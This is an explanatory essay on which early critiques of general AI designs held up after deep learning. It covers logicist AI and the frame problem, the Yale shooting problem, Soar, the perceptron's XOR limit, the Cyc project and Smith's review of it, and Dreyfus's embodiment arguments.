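# Which early critiques of general AI designs held up after deep learning

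## What designs were being criticised, and how can an old critique be judged now?

Artificial general intelligence means a machine that can do the whole range of tasks people do by thinking, rather than a single task such as chess. Researchers have proposed designs for such a machine since the 1950s, and for nearly as long, other researchers and philosophers have argued that particular designs could never work. Many of these arguments date from the late 1980s to the 2000s, when no system was general enough to settle them. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has dominated the field since about 2012 and now makes it possible to test those arguments.

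Around 1990, critics were judging symbolic AI, cognitive architectures and connectionist networks. Current textbooks still distinguish between symbols and networks. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes symbolic AI as a top-down approach that starts from reasoning, and connectionism as a bottom-up approach in which intelligence emerges from many small interacting elements.

### Symbols, sentences and rules

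Symbolic AI represents knowledge as discrete symbols and manipulates them by explicit rules. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who helped found the field, claimed in 1976 that any symbol system "of sufficient size can be organized further to exhibit general intelligence" (quoted in Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis*). They also claimed the converse, that analysis would show anything generally intelligent to be such a system.

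Logicist AI, a branch of symbolic AI, writes knowledge as formal logic and reasons by deduction. John McCarthy, another founder, proposed a similar approach in 1958, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the plan was to formalise common-sense reasoning with ideas from philosophical logic. Nilsson's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* (1987) gives the example of a robot that paints boxes green. Suppose the robot's knowledge base, the set of sentences in its memory, contains the sentences "all blue things are boxes" and "object G17 is blue". The robot also has a production rule, an instruction of the form "if this condition holds, do that". If the knowledge base contains a sentence stating that some object is a box, the rule makes the robot paint that object green.

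The robot does nothing yet, because no sentence states that G17 is a box. The rule applies only after a reasoning step derives that sentence from the other two. The method is attractive because the derived sentence would be just as useful for stacking or counting boxes, which the designer may never have had in mind. Logicists expected a machine to become generally intelligent once it held enough true sentences for a general-purpose reasoner to work out what to do in any situation. Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, relied on much the same idea.

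Nilsson was more careful than the programme's reputation suggests. He expected successful systems to combine several techniques, and he wrote that nobody yet knew how far the logical approach could be pushed while staying reasonably efficient. He also pointed out that the name of a symbol such as "Box" is only a reminder for the designer, who could just as well have written "G011". Explaining how such a symbol is connected to actual boxes is the problem of grounding, which is central to several of the later critiques.

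### Cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture is a designed set of memories, processes and control rules meant to support all of thinking. It stays fixed while the system's knowledge changes. The standard example is Soar, which Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) presented as a foundation for general intelligence.

Soar treats every task as a search. In the eight puzzle, where eight numbered tiles and one gap sit on a three-by-three board, each arrangement of the tiles is a state and each slide of a tile is an operator. Soar searches for a sequence of slides that produces the wanted arrangement. It keeps its long-term knowledge in production rules, which help it choose among the possible moves. When the rules don't determine a move, Soar makes choosing one a subgoal and searches for the answer in the same way. It then stores the result as a new production rule so that it can choose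 without searching next time. Soar's designers called this process chunking. They expected general intelligence to come from this small set of mechanisms working on a growing stock of knowledge.

Soar is itself a symbolic system, so the families overlap. By 1987 it had solved the standard toy puzzles and reproduced about a quarter of R1, an industrial program of 3,300 rules that configured computers. Laird and colleagues listed what it still lacked: deliberate planning, taking on new tasks automatically, creating new representations, recovering from mistakes in learning, and dealing with an outside environment. They expected to add most of these without major extensions to Soar. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes modules added since then, including reinforcement learning, memories for events and for facts, and a system for visual and spatial information.

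### Networks that learn

Connectionism was the name for neural network research in the 1980s and 1990s. A neural network consists of many simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in the next. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number that depends on the total. Units are usually arranged in layers. The input layer takes in the data, such as the brightness of each point in a picture, the output layer gives the answer, and any layers in between are called hidden layers.

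The network's knowledge is stored in its weights, which training sets by gradient descent instead of people writing the knowledge by hand. The procedure gives the network an example and measures the error between its output and the right answer. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Suppose a single unit multiplies its one input by its one weight. If the input is 2, the weight is 1 and the right answer is 3, the output is 2, which is too low by 1. The usual rule changes the weight by a small constant (say 0.1) times the shortfall (1) times the input (2), so the weight becomes 1.2 and the output 2.4. A few more rounds bring the output close to 3.

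Hidden units are hard to train because the examples don't include correct outputs for them. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams addressed this by sending the error backward through the network. Their method, back-propagation, calculates each hidden unit's error from the errors of the units it feeds, in proportion to the connecting weights, and repeats the calculation layer by layer down to the input. This gives gradient descent a direction for every weight, using about as much computation as running the network once more.

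Connectionists expected a network to become generally intelligent by using one general procedure to learn, from examples, the internal representations each ability needed. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) quotes the movement's leaders in the mid-1980s, who hoped to explain human thought where conventional computing had failed.

Around 1990, neural networks and symbolic systems both had modest results. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, found that the networks learned a little but showed few signs of becoming "smart", while the symbolic systems were shrewd from the start but had no common sense.

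### From the perceptron to the language model

Neural networks are as old as AI. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an image recogniser with one layer of adjustable weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of such machines, in 1969. Symbolic AI dominated the next two decades. Neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s, according to *Between the Booms*, a history of the field's lean years in Communications of the ACM.

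Back-propagation revived interest in neural networks. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed that hidden units came to represent important features of a task through training alone. The revival happened largely outside the leading AI departments, and a general loss of interest in AI soon followed. The market for expert systems, commercial programs that encoded a specialist's rules, collapsed in the late 1980s, and attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. By about 1992, statistical methods trained on large collections of text had replaced most hand-written rules in language processing, so the first approach to displace symbolic AI there was statistical rather than neural. Neural networks had one notable commercial success in the 1990s, reading the digits on bank cheques.

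The turning point came in 2012 with AlexNet, a deep network that Geoffrey Hinton and two students entered in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* gives its error rate as 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. The network had 60 million parameters, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, a network built for translation. It relies on attention, a mechanism that processes each word by drawing on other words in the text according to their relevance.

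The leading general AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which learn by predicting text and are usually built on transformers. Even doubters of connectionism accept that connectionist models underlie these systems. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), which defends one of the best-known objections to connectionism, states this in its opening.

### Four checks, and a problem with two inputs

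A critique usually contains several claims, and some can be true while others are false. The symbolists' loss therefore doesn't mean that the critics of symbolic AI were right and the critics of networks wrong. Four checks separate the true claims from the false ones.

- *Outcome*: did the design fail, as the critic predicted?
- *Reason*: was the stated cause the real one? IEEE Spectrum puts the crash in expert systems down to specialised hardware that could not compete with cheap desktop computers, which has nothing to do with whether rules can capture common sense.
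- *Reach*: does the argument cover later versions of the design? Rothschild points out that deep learning's successes belong to many-layered networks trained by back-propagation, usually in specific forms such as the transformer, and not to neural networks in general. An objection to the networks of 1988 may have been sound and still miss these.
- *Remedy*: did progress need the alternative that the critic recommended?

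The best-known result about perceptrons is small enough to put through all four by hand. XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A perceptron with no hidden units has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and a threshold θ. It gives 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR it must satisfy four conditions:

| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
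|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the middle two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ, which violates the last condition. Therefore no weights satisfy all the conditions, however much training data is used.

Adding one hidden unit solves the problem. In the solution that Rumelhart and colleagues drew, the hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5 and receives both inputs with weight 1, so it switches on only when both are 1. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives the two inputs with weight 1 each and the hidden unit with weight −2. For inputs 1 and 0, the total is 1, so the output is 1. For inputs 1 and 1, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output is 0.

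The critique is right that a network without hidden units cannot compute XOR, and it always will be. It is also right about the reason, which is that such a network tends to map similar inputs to similar outputs. XOR requires the reverse, since 0,0 and 1,1 differ in both positions but need the same output.

Reach is where it stops. The XOR proof does not apply once there is a hidden unit. Minsky and Papert did prove theorems about machines with a hidden layer, and Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, goes through them. To tell whether an odd number of inputs are on (XOR is the case of two inputs), at least one hidden unit must have a connection to every input, however many there are. That is a real cost, but a network can pay it, and the hidden unit in the solution above does. Minsky and Papert knew that enough hidden units could represent any such function. What nobody had was a learning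 rule for them as dependable as the one for the simple perceptron. Their opinion of deeper networks went beyond anything they had proved, and they labelled it as opinion: an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", which they called an important research problem to confirm or reject. Back-propagation went a long way towards rejecting it, though without the perceptron rule's guarantee of success. (The new edition of 1988 argued that networks would not scale, a separate claim that XOR does not decide.)

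The remedy Minsky and Papert proposed has held up worst. As an example of how to do computer vision properly, they described a program that finds edges, assembles them into outlines and recovers solid objects by explicit steps. But a perceptron needed one more unit to compute XOR, and recognising photographs eventually took a much larger network and a great many examples.

### Hazards of hindsight

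XOR is unusually easy to judge because the critique makes an exact claim. Most critiques are in prose, and a loosely worded one can look prophetic whatever happens. In a 1990 essay, Minsky wrote that connectionist networks lacked the architecture for adequate short-term memory, and that versatile machines would need larger architectures able to manage several kinds of representation. Attention lets a transformer draw on earlier text, so one reader could call it the missing architecture and credit Minsky with foresight. Another could point out that a transformer is largely one kind of block repeated, which is the sort of uniformity he complained of. His wording permits both readings. He also made a more definite claim, that networks with so little structure could not deal with the composite structures that parsing a sentence requires. Vaswani and colleagues later applied the transformer to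 parsing successfully. That claim is the better one to judge, though Minsky was writing about the networks of his day.

A critic can also be right that a design has not yet done something and wrong that it never will, and critics often make both claims together. Rothschild quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who wrote in 2002 that connectionist successes had mostly been in pattern recognition, and that there were "principled reasons" why such models could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. The first claim was fair in 2002, but it does not support the second, which covers all networks of this kind, including those nobody had built. Rothschild thinks the opponents of connectionism seem to have favoured the wrong approach, though he leaves room for debate about how systematic the new systems are.

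Claims about what AI cannot yet do go out of date quickly. In 2021 IEEE Spectrum reported that deep-learning systems could not transfer their abilities from one task to another because their makers built them for narrow purposes. By 2026 a single language model could write poetry and solve Olympiad mathematics problems. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made a safer claim in 2019, in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*. He said that the smartest systems "today" had less common sense than a house cat, which limited the claim to systems of that time. Defenders of a design can also misuse "not yet". Newell and Simon's phrase "of sufficient size" lets them blame any failure on the system still being too small.

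Selective memory also skews the record. The same 2019 article describes Hinton, LeCun and their colleague Yoshua Bengio as heretics who turned out to be right. They were, but heretics who persisted and were wrong don't win prizes. In 1996 the philosopher Andy Clark listed artificial life, a programme that included simulated evolution and insect-like robots, beside symbolic AI and connectionism as one of the three main approaches to the field. It faded as a unified discipline, and anyone who predicted that gets little credit now because few people still ask about it. The critiques still in circulation are mostly those whose targets became important or whose authors were already eminent, so counting hits and misses among them is a poor guide to how often arguments of this kind are right.

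Famous critiques also get misremembered. Minsky said in 1994 that *Perceptrons* was "often cited but never read". Hinton, who began graduate work three years after it appeared, remembers that the field was convinced the book had shown neural networks to be nonsense. He adds that this claim was not in the book.

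## Did the attempt to write down common sense fail for the reasons its critics gave?

Of the designs that critics attacked around 1990, logicist AI had the clearest plan. People would write down common knowledge in formal logic, and a general-purpose reasoner would work out the rest. Two projects set out to do this on a large scale. *The Naive Physics Perplex* (Davis, 1998) describes the first, Patrick Hayes's 1978 proposal to state in formal sentences all the physics that ordinary people rely on. The second, Lenat's Cyc, began in 1984 and aimed to cover the rest of common sense as well. Neither led to general intelligence. The critics had expected this for several different reasons, some of which have held up much better than others.

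### The gun that unloads itself

The oldest difficulty is reasoning about change. Logicists often describe a changing world with the situation calculus, a notation in which each event leads from one situation to the next and axioms state what is true in each. In an example from *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986), John wakes up and then eats breakfast. The axiom for waking up implies that John is awake straight afterwards, but no axiom covers the effect of breakfast on being awake, so it does not follow that he is awake after breakfast.

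Whoever writes the axioms can add one for each fact that an event leaves unchanged, such as that eating breakfast does not open the windows or repaint the car. With 100 facts and 50 kinds of event, there are 5,000 pairs to consider, and nearly all the axioms would cover facts that the event does not change. McCarthy and Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969.

A natural way out is to assume that a fact persists unless there is reason to think otherwise. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this assumption, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. People do withdraw conclusions, as when a student who usually meets her supervisor on Thursdays expects to see him next Thursday until she hears that he will be away. Around 1980, several researchers, including McCarthy and Drew McDermott, devised nonmonotonic logics, which allow such withdrawals.

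McCarthy's version, circumscription, assumes that a fact carries over from one situation to the next unless it is abnormal with respect to the event in between. The reasoner considers models, which are complete accounts of what is true at each point in time, and keeps the minimal ones. A model is minimal if no other model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own.

Hanks and McDermott, who both worked at Yale, tried this on a story so simple that nobody could doubt the right answer. The Yale shooting problem has four axioms:

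1. The person is alive at the start.
2. Loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting makes the person dead, and being alive is abnormal with respect to that shooting.
4. A fact that is true before an event is still true after it, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event.

Somebody loads the gun, waits, and shoots. Everyone expects the person to die. But two models turn out to be minimal:

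| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead | shooting ends being alive |
| Unintended | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive | waiting ends being loaded |

Every model must contain at least one abnormality. If there were none, the gun would stay loaded through the wait, and axiom 3 would then produce one. Each of these two models has exactly one, and neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so the logic gives no reason to prefer the first. Only what is true in both models follows, so all we can conclude about the person after the shot is that they are either alive or dead.

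The unintended model comes from reasoning backward. If we assume that the person survives the shot, since facts normally persist, then the gun was not loaded at the time of the shot. It was loaded before the wait, so waiting must have unloaded it. Reasoning forward in time gives the intended model. People therefore want to prefer models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible, but Hanks and McDermott found no way to express that preference in circumscription or in the two rival logics they tried.

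Some conflicts between defaults have no answer. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, a logic should draw no conclusion about whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. The gun story is more damaging because people know the answer and the logic doesn't produce it.

The paper won a prize at the main American AI conference in 1986, and a revised version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, appeared in a journal in 1987. Researchers soon solved the puzzle itself. Yoav Shoham built a logic around the late-abnormality rule, and Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that people could write the rule into it. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989), Baker and Ginsberg remarked on the flurry of responses and added their own.

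The repairs left another of Hanks and McDermott's complaints unanswered. Circumscription was supposed to be a simple addition to logic that would work for any subject, but now an author had to decide first which conclusions were sensible and then find a formula that produced them. Even the late-abnormality rule suits only some stories. If years pass between the loading and the shot, it is reasonable to think that somebody has emptied the gun. Hanks and McDermott wrote that the axioms for circumscription usually ended up as "hopefully harmless decorations" on the real theory.

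### McDermott gives up on axioms

McDermott had been an enthusiastic logicist who helped invent nonmonotonic logic, wrote axioms for time, and co-wrote a textbook based on the approach. He abandoned logicism in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987).

The logicists wanted to write down the knowledge first and design programs to use it later. This order makes sense for deduction, because what follows deductively from a set of axioms depends only on the axioms. Two sound programs may differ in speed but can't reach contradictory conclusions from consistent axioms, so an author can judge the axioms before anyone has written a program.

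McDermott objected that very few interesting inferences are deductions. Suppose a mechanic finds that a car won't start and its headlights are dim, and concludes that the battery is flat. This is good reasoning, but it isn't deduction, because a corroded cable would have the same effects. His conclusion depends on how he searches for explanations and compares them, which a list of true sentences about cars doesn't specify. Until somebody writes a program for that searching and comparing, the axioms show little about whether the reasoning will work. The gun story was evidence that adding defaults would not turn such inferences back into a kind of deduction.

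A journal published responses to McDermott's paper from both sides. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed that most reasoning is not deduction, but thought McDermott was too pessimistic about writing knowledge down first. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought he had not gone far enough. They compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus but hopes somebody will find a mistake in the reasoning.

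McCarthy sorted the objections into real and imaginary ones in *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986). He stayed optimistic but thought solving all the problems might take a long time. He listed the qualification problem first, that nobody can state every condition on which an action's success depends, and the frame problem second. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he also granted that there was no obvious way to set up a general logical framework for everyday physics.

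Later work supported McDermott's criticism of Hayes's large-scale plan. Davis reports that researchers on common-sense physics moved from a single theory to microworlds, each covering a small range of phenomena. Logic has done best in fields such as checking mathematical proofs, where the inferences really are deductions, and McDermott had drawn the same boundary.

### Cyc and the knowledge pump

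Lenat came to Cyc from a different direction. In the 1970s he wrote AM, a program that explored mathematics by applying a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, to about a hundred simple concepts. One heuristic proposed a looser version of any concept that had very few examples. AM arrived at natural numbers and prime numbers and then ran out of interesting things to try.

Its successor, EURISKO, could also modify its own heuristics. It ran for several thousand hours in half a dozen fields and in 1981 helped Lenat win a tournament for a space-battle game, with a fleet that looked absurd to experienced players. Then it dried up too. (Other researchers complained that they could not reproduce AM from its published description, and Lenat did not release the code of either program, so the lesson he drew from them rests largely on his own account.)

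Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) concluded in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that both programs had known too little, and compared them to a campfire that goes out because it is small and far from any trees. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, brought evidence that knowledge could replace search. It came from Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. For one compound, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about how atoms bond cut this to about 14.7 million, rules for reading a mass spectrograph and some basic chemistry cut it to about 1.1 million, and rules for another kind of measurement left a single structure.

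Expert systems such as Dendral contained detailed knowledge of only one subject. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a program for skin diseases that examines a rusty car and diagnoses measles. People avoid such mistakes by falling back on general knowledge or on an analogy with some distant subject. A machine would need most of what everybody knows to do the same. Lenat and Feigenbaum did not think it could simply learn this, because a learner that starts out knowing little learns new things slowly.

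They therefore proposed that people write a broad stock of common sense into the machine by hand. Once the machine knew enough to understand text, it would learn more by reading, and once it had caught up with human knowledge it would make its own discoveries. They estimated that the stock would need under a million frames, each roughly the entry for one concept. One estimate multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each. Minsky reached another by assuming that people store four new things an hour over the 200,000 hours from birth to age 21. The project would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade.

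Cyc was meant to contain the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out. Lenat (1995) gives examples in *CYC*: nobody eats while asleep, a person's nose is normally visible and their heart is not, and cutting a lump of peanut butter in half leaves two smaller lumps, but cutting a table in half doesn't leave two smaller tables.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show how Cyc uses such sentences to infer that a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The knowledge base holds rules to the effect that people love their children, that a daughter is a child of her parent, that a first step is an accomplishment, that the accomplishments of those you love make you happy, and that happy people smile. Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling and combines this with the rules, two at a time, until it derives a contradiction, so the assumption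 must be false. Since each rule holds only by default, the result is a strong argument and not a proof. If other rules support the opposite answer, Cyc compares the arguments on each side.

By 1995 Cyc had taken about a person-century of work and contained about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. Lenat wrote that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd had started out "knowing we had little chance of success", but that the system was approaching the point where reading and machine learning could take over. He had very high hopes for the next ten years.

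The takeover didn't happen. Liu's *Cyc*, a 2025 obituary for the project, puts the totals at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. The project took ten times the labour and four times the money estimated in 1987.

Cyc found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Lucid, which sold the technology, helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request in English and get candidates along with the chain of reasoning behind each choice. Lucid was also working with banks and planning a personal assistant. These services are useful, but ordinary database and search companies sell mostly similar ones, so they are weak evidence that broad common sense gave Cyc an advantage.

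Benchmarks might have supplied better evidence, but Cyc never posted results on the public tests other researchers used to compare their systems. Lenat had little regard for academic AI, and Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the mid-1990s, kept the system closed and relied increasingly on commercial work for income. The few outsiders who tried it found it hard to use. The verdict on Cyc therefore rests on its missed deadlines and on the lack of public test results showing how much common sense it had.

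### The reviewer's questions

In 1991 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed an expanded version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, with a long review by Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, and their reply. In the review, *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*, Smith accused them of jumping from broad intuitions, such as that intelligence takes a lot of knowledge, to detailed proposals for entering it, and skipping the conceptual questions in between.

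One of these questions was whether a sentence has the same content wherever and whenever someone uses it. "The meeting starts in an hour" means a different starting time when said at nine than at ten. Another was whether a machine's symbols mean anything to the machine, or only to the people who read them. An encyclopedia, for example, contains many truths but doesn't understand them. Smith held that a system has to take part in the world it represents, and that its meanings depend partly on what it does there.

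Lenat and Feigenbaum disagreed with Smith about method as much as about meaning. In 1987 they had argued that intelligence was so poorly understood that the way to learn about it was to build large programs and be surprised by them. They claimed that formalising had never driven progress in any early science. They proposed to describe perception, emotion and movement in sentences, in enough detail for Cyc to reason about people who see, feel and move. They and Smith differed over whether such descriptions are enough, and they expected the finished knowledge base to settle the question.

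Smith was proved right about context within a few years, as Lenat's own history of the project shows. The builders at first removed as much context as they could from assertions and put them all in one large pool. Later they had to add a way of tagging each assertion with the settings in which it is true. The assertion that you can see people's noses, for example, is false in total darkness. By 1995 Cyc had hundreds of contexts, including ones for weddings, camping trips and driving a car.

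Cyc's failure gives less support to Smith's claim about taking part in the world. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had long argued that people see what is relevant without working it out from stored facts, drew a similar conclusion about the body. But Cyc didn't get far enough for a lack of participation to be what stopped it. Language models are a better test of Smith's claim because they read well without acting in the world.

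### Exceptions, and a theorem prover that nobody missed

Minsky's objection did not depend on a theory of meaning. In his 1990 essay, he wrote that a rule can look general within a small domain, but more exceptions turn up each time the domain widens. Engineers could therefore build robots to assemble intricate machinery in factories, where conditions stay constant, but not robots to help with housework, because everyday life is too disorderly for universally valid axioms. He proposed combining several kinds of representation so that one could take over where another failed.

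Cyc's builders ran into the exceptions Minsky had predicted. Lenat and Marcus describe how a person entering knowledge about horses would note that a horse has one head, generalise that to animals, and then have to allow for two-headed calves, hydras and Cerberus, and for exceptions to the exceptions. The work continued, though, as defaults and contexts handled many of the exceptions, and general rules sometimes saved a great deal of work. Telling apart any two of 10,000 common kinds of living thing would take about a hundred million separate rules, so the builders instead loaded the biological classification and added one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

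Reasoning over the whole knowledge base was the more serious problem. Cyc's builders wanted a language in which they could state anything that people say, including what one person believes about another's wishes. But deduction is slower in a richer language. So they kept the rich language for stating knowledge and wrote special reasoners that work on redundant copies of that knowledge. One stores in advance every consequence of relations such as "is located in", so that it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of following dozens of links. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

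Cyc kept its general theorem prover, the only part that could in principle handle any question, as a last resort. Lenat writes in a footnote that more than a million queries in a row had called on it and timed out. The team had quietly turned it off about ten years before he wrote this, which made Cyc slightly faster.

That footnote is the best evidence on McDermott's critique, and it supports him only in part. He argued that deduction is the wrong kind of inference. Cyc's builders found that general deduction was too slow to be useful, which is a different problem and one logicists had always known they might face. Nilsson had left open how far logic could go with a reasonable amount of computation. But McDermott also held that knowledge can't be separated from the program that uses it, and here Cyc supports him. When a new application ran too slowly, the team asked human experts how they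 avoided such cumbersome reasoning, and often wrote a new reasoner, sometimes with its own representation, so the axioms alone did not show what the system would be able to work out.

Lenat and Feigenbaum took the opposite view in 1987. Under the heading "Knowledge Is All There Is", they supposed that intelligence needed no sophisticated, undiscovered control structure, since any reasoning strategy was just more knowledge. But Cyc ended up with eleven hundred reasoners, which count as knowledge only if the word covers programs too. Lenat and Marcus admit that the team had fallen into a trap by assuming that one representation would do, which comes close to conceding Minsky's point. Cyc is also a partial test of his remedy. It ended up with many representations and many methods and still didn't become generally intelligent, but it lacked the learned, approximate connections that Minsky wanted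 from neural networks.

The other obstacle was labour, which the critics emphasised less. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally produced less in total, because they lost coherence and spent more effort on management. More money therefore could not speed up the work much. In 2023 people still checked each axiom, nearly three decades after the system was supposed to be learning mainly by reading.

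### Was knowledge the bottleneck after all?

In 1995 Lenat used two sentences to show why a machine needs common sense before it can read: "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and "The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence." "They" refers to the police in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together do not resolve such cases, but that they are trivial for anyone who already knows a few things about police and demonstrators.

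Sentences of this kind later became a standard test, the Winograd schema challenge. By 2019 language models, which learn from statistics about words, were getting about nine in ten of them right without any hand-written seed. Writers rely on knowledge they leave unsaid, and a system that predicts their next words well has to behave as though it shares that knowledge. For example, "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" makes sense only if horses have heads and barns don't. Lenat had assumed that a machine could not learn such knowledge from text. Cyc's staff went through random texts looking for sentences like this one and wrote down the knowledge needed to understand each. Training a language model extracts something similar from billions of sentences, though not in a form that anyone can read directly.

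Lenat deserves credit for identifying the lack of ordinary knowledge as a bottleneck in AI, though his method of supplying that knowledge may not have been his only mistake. When most researchers were building narrow systems, he insisted that competence in unfamiliar situations depends on a vast store of ordinary knowledge. The success of models trained on a large part of all written text fits that view better than it fits a search for a few laws of thought. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, wholeheartedly agrees that AI needs a great deal of knowledge of the world built in, and treats how to encode it as the open question.

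Lenat was also wrong about the form and amount of knowledge required. He and Feigenbaum argued that much of it must be explicit, so that a program could inspect, check and reuse it, and that it would come to about a million items. Language models have billions or trillions of weights, and no single weight represents the fact that horses have heads.

He was wrong about learning, too. The warning about learning slowly from a small start is true of neural networks, which need far more text than any person reads. It did not matter, because enough text and computing power existed to make slow learning work. "If only our neural net were big enough", Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote in 1987, in a list of things that lazy theorists wish for. It turned out to be a reasonable wish. (The computer scientist Rich Sutton later called it a "bitter lesson" that general methods with more computation tend to beat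 knowledge built in by hand.)

Besides broad knowledge, systems needed better ways to use it, as McDermott would have expected. Since 2024 developers have made large gains in reasoning by training models on problems with checkable answers, as well as by giving them more text.

McDermott's argument was aimed at people who wrote the knowledge first and left the program for later. It does not count against language models, because a neural network's weights both hold what it has learned and determine what it does. Progress did not follow the critics' advice either. McDermott thought that AI researchers must resign themselves to writing programs, Minsky wanted an organised mixture of methods, and Smith wanted systems that take part in the world. The systems that finally answered Lenat's pronoun questions learned to do it by predicting text.

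### The case for explicit knowledge after ChatGPT

In 1987, Lenat argued that explicit knowledge was necessary for competence. He was still defending explicit knowledge in the summer of 2023, when he published his last statement of the argument with the psychologist Gary Marcus, a month before he died. By then he argued that it was necessary for trust.

Lenat and Marcus list 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have. The first is explanation. A system that is asked repeatedly why it gave an answer should be able to trace its reasoning back to basic facts and say where each came from. Others include revising conclusions when new information arrives, following what one person believes about another, and knowing the limits of its own knowledge. They report that ChatGPT told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether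 he dies in the play. It also gave a physician a reference to a journal article that did not exist. They propose combining a language model with a logical system. The language model's answer could be treated as suspect if the logical system found no argument to support it, and a conclusion reached by logic could be treated as suspect if nothing like it appeared in anything people have written.

Examples like the Romeo blunder are dated because they come from models of early 2023, and the broader claim that language models reason badly has not held up now that models can solve Olympiad mathematics problems. The point about explanation has held up better. Cyc records every step and source behind each conclusion, and that record is the reasoning. A language model can also explain its answers, often well, but nothing in its design guarantees that the explanation matches the computation that produced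 the answer.

Cyc's record of its reasoning is only as good as its rules. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that a long chain of statements that are each usually true can end in a false one. An auditor can use the record to find the weak step, which is very useful in medicine or law, but the record doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is right.

The most direct recent reply comes from people who share the aim. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) accepts the list of 16 abilities, adds two, and agrees that language models are unreliable because they match patterns instead of reasoning. It rejects Cyc as the partner for them because Cyc is proprietary and complex, and notes that interest in it outside Cycorp was lukewarm. It also describes the mainstream as using ever more data and hardware for marginally better results, a claim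 that progress over the following year and a half has contradicted. Its practical objection to Cyc is harder to answer, because Lenat's case for a combined system depends on what Cyc would add to a language model, and nobody outside the company can measure that while Cyc stays closed.

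## Did machines turn out to need bodies and direct experience?

Language models read and write well without ever having moved an object or felt pain, which seems to count against the claim that a mind needs a body. That claim covers at least three arguments with different premises and targets, so one can be wrong without the others being wrong. Hubert Dreyfus argued that common sense is a skill that nobody can write down as rules. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, argued that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued that engineers should build perception and movement first and let reasoning come later.

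### Seeing what matters

Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT in the 1960s, and his critique of AI drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people deal with everyday things through practised skill before they have any theory of them. His book on the subject first came out in 1972. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, its third edition, looks back over the argument, which comes down to four steps:

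1. To act sensibly, a person has to pick out the few facts that matter in a situation from the very many that are true.
2. People do this through know-how, together with their interests, feelings and bodily abilities, and not by consulting stored facts.
3. A symbolic program has only facts and rules. Rules for finding the relevant facts are more items of the same kind, so adding them may make matters worse.
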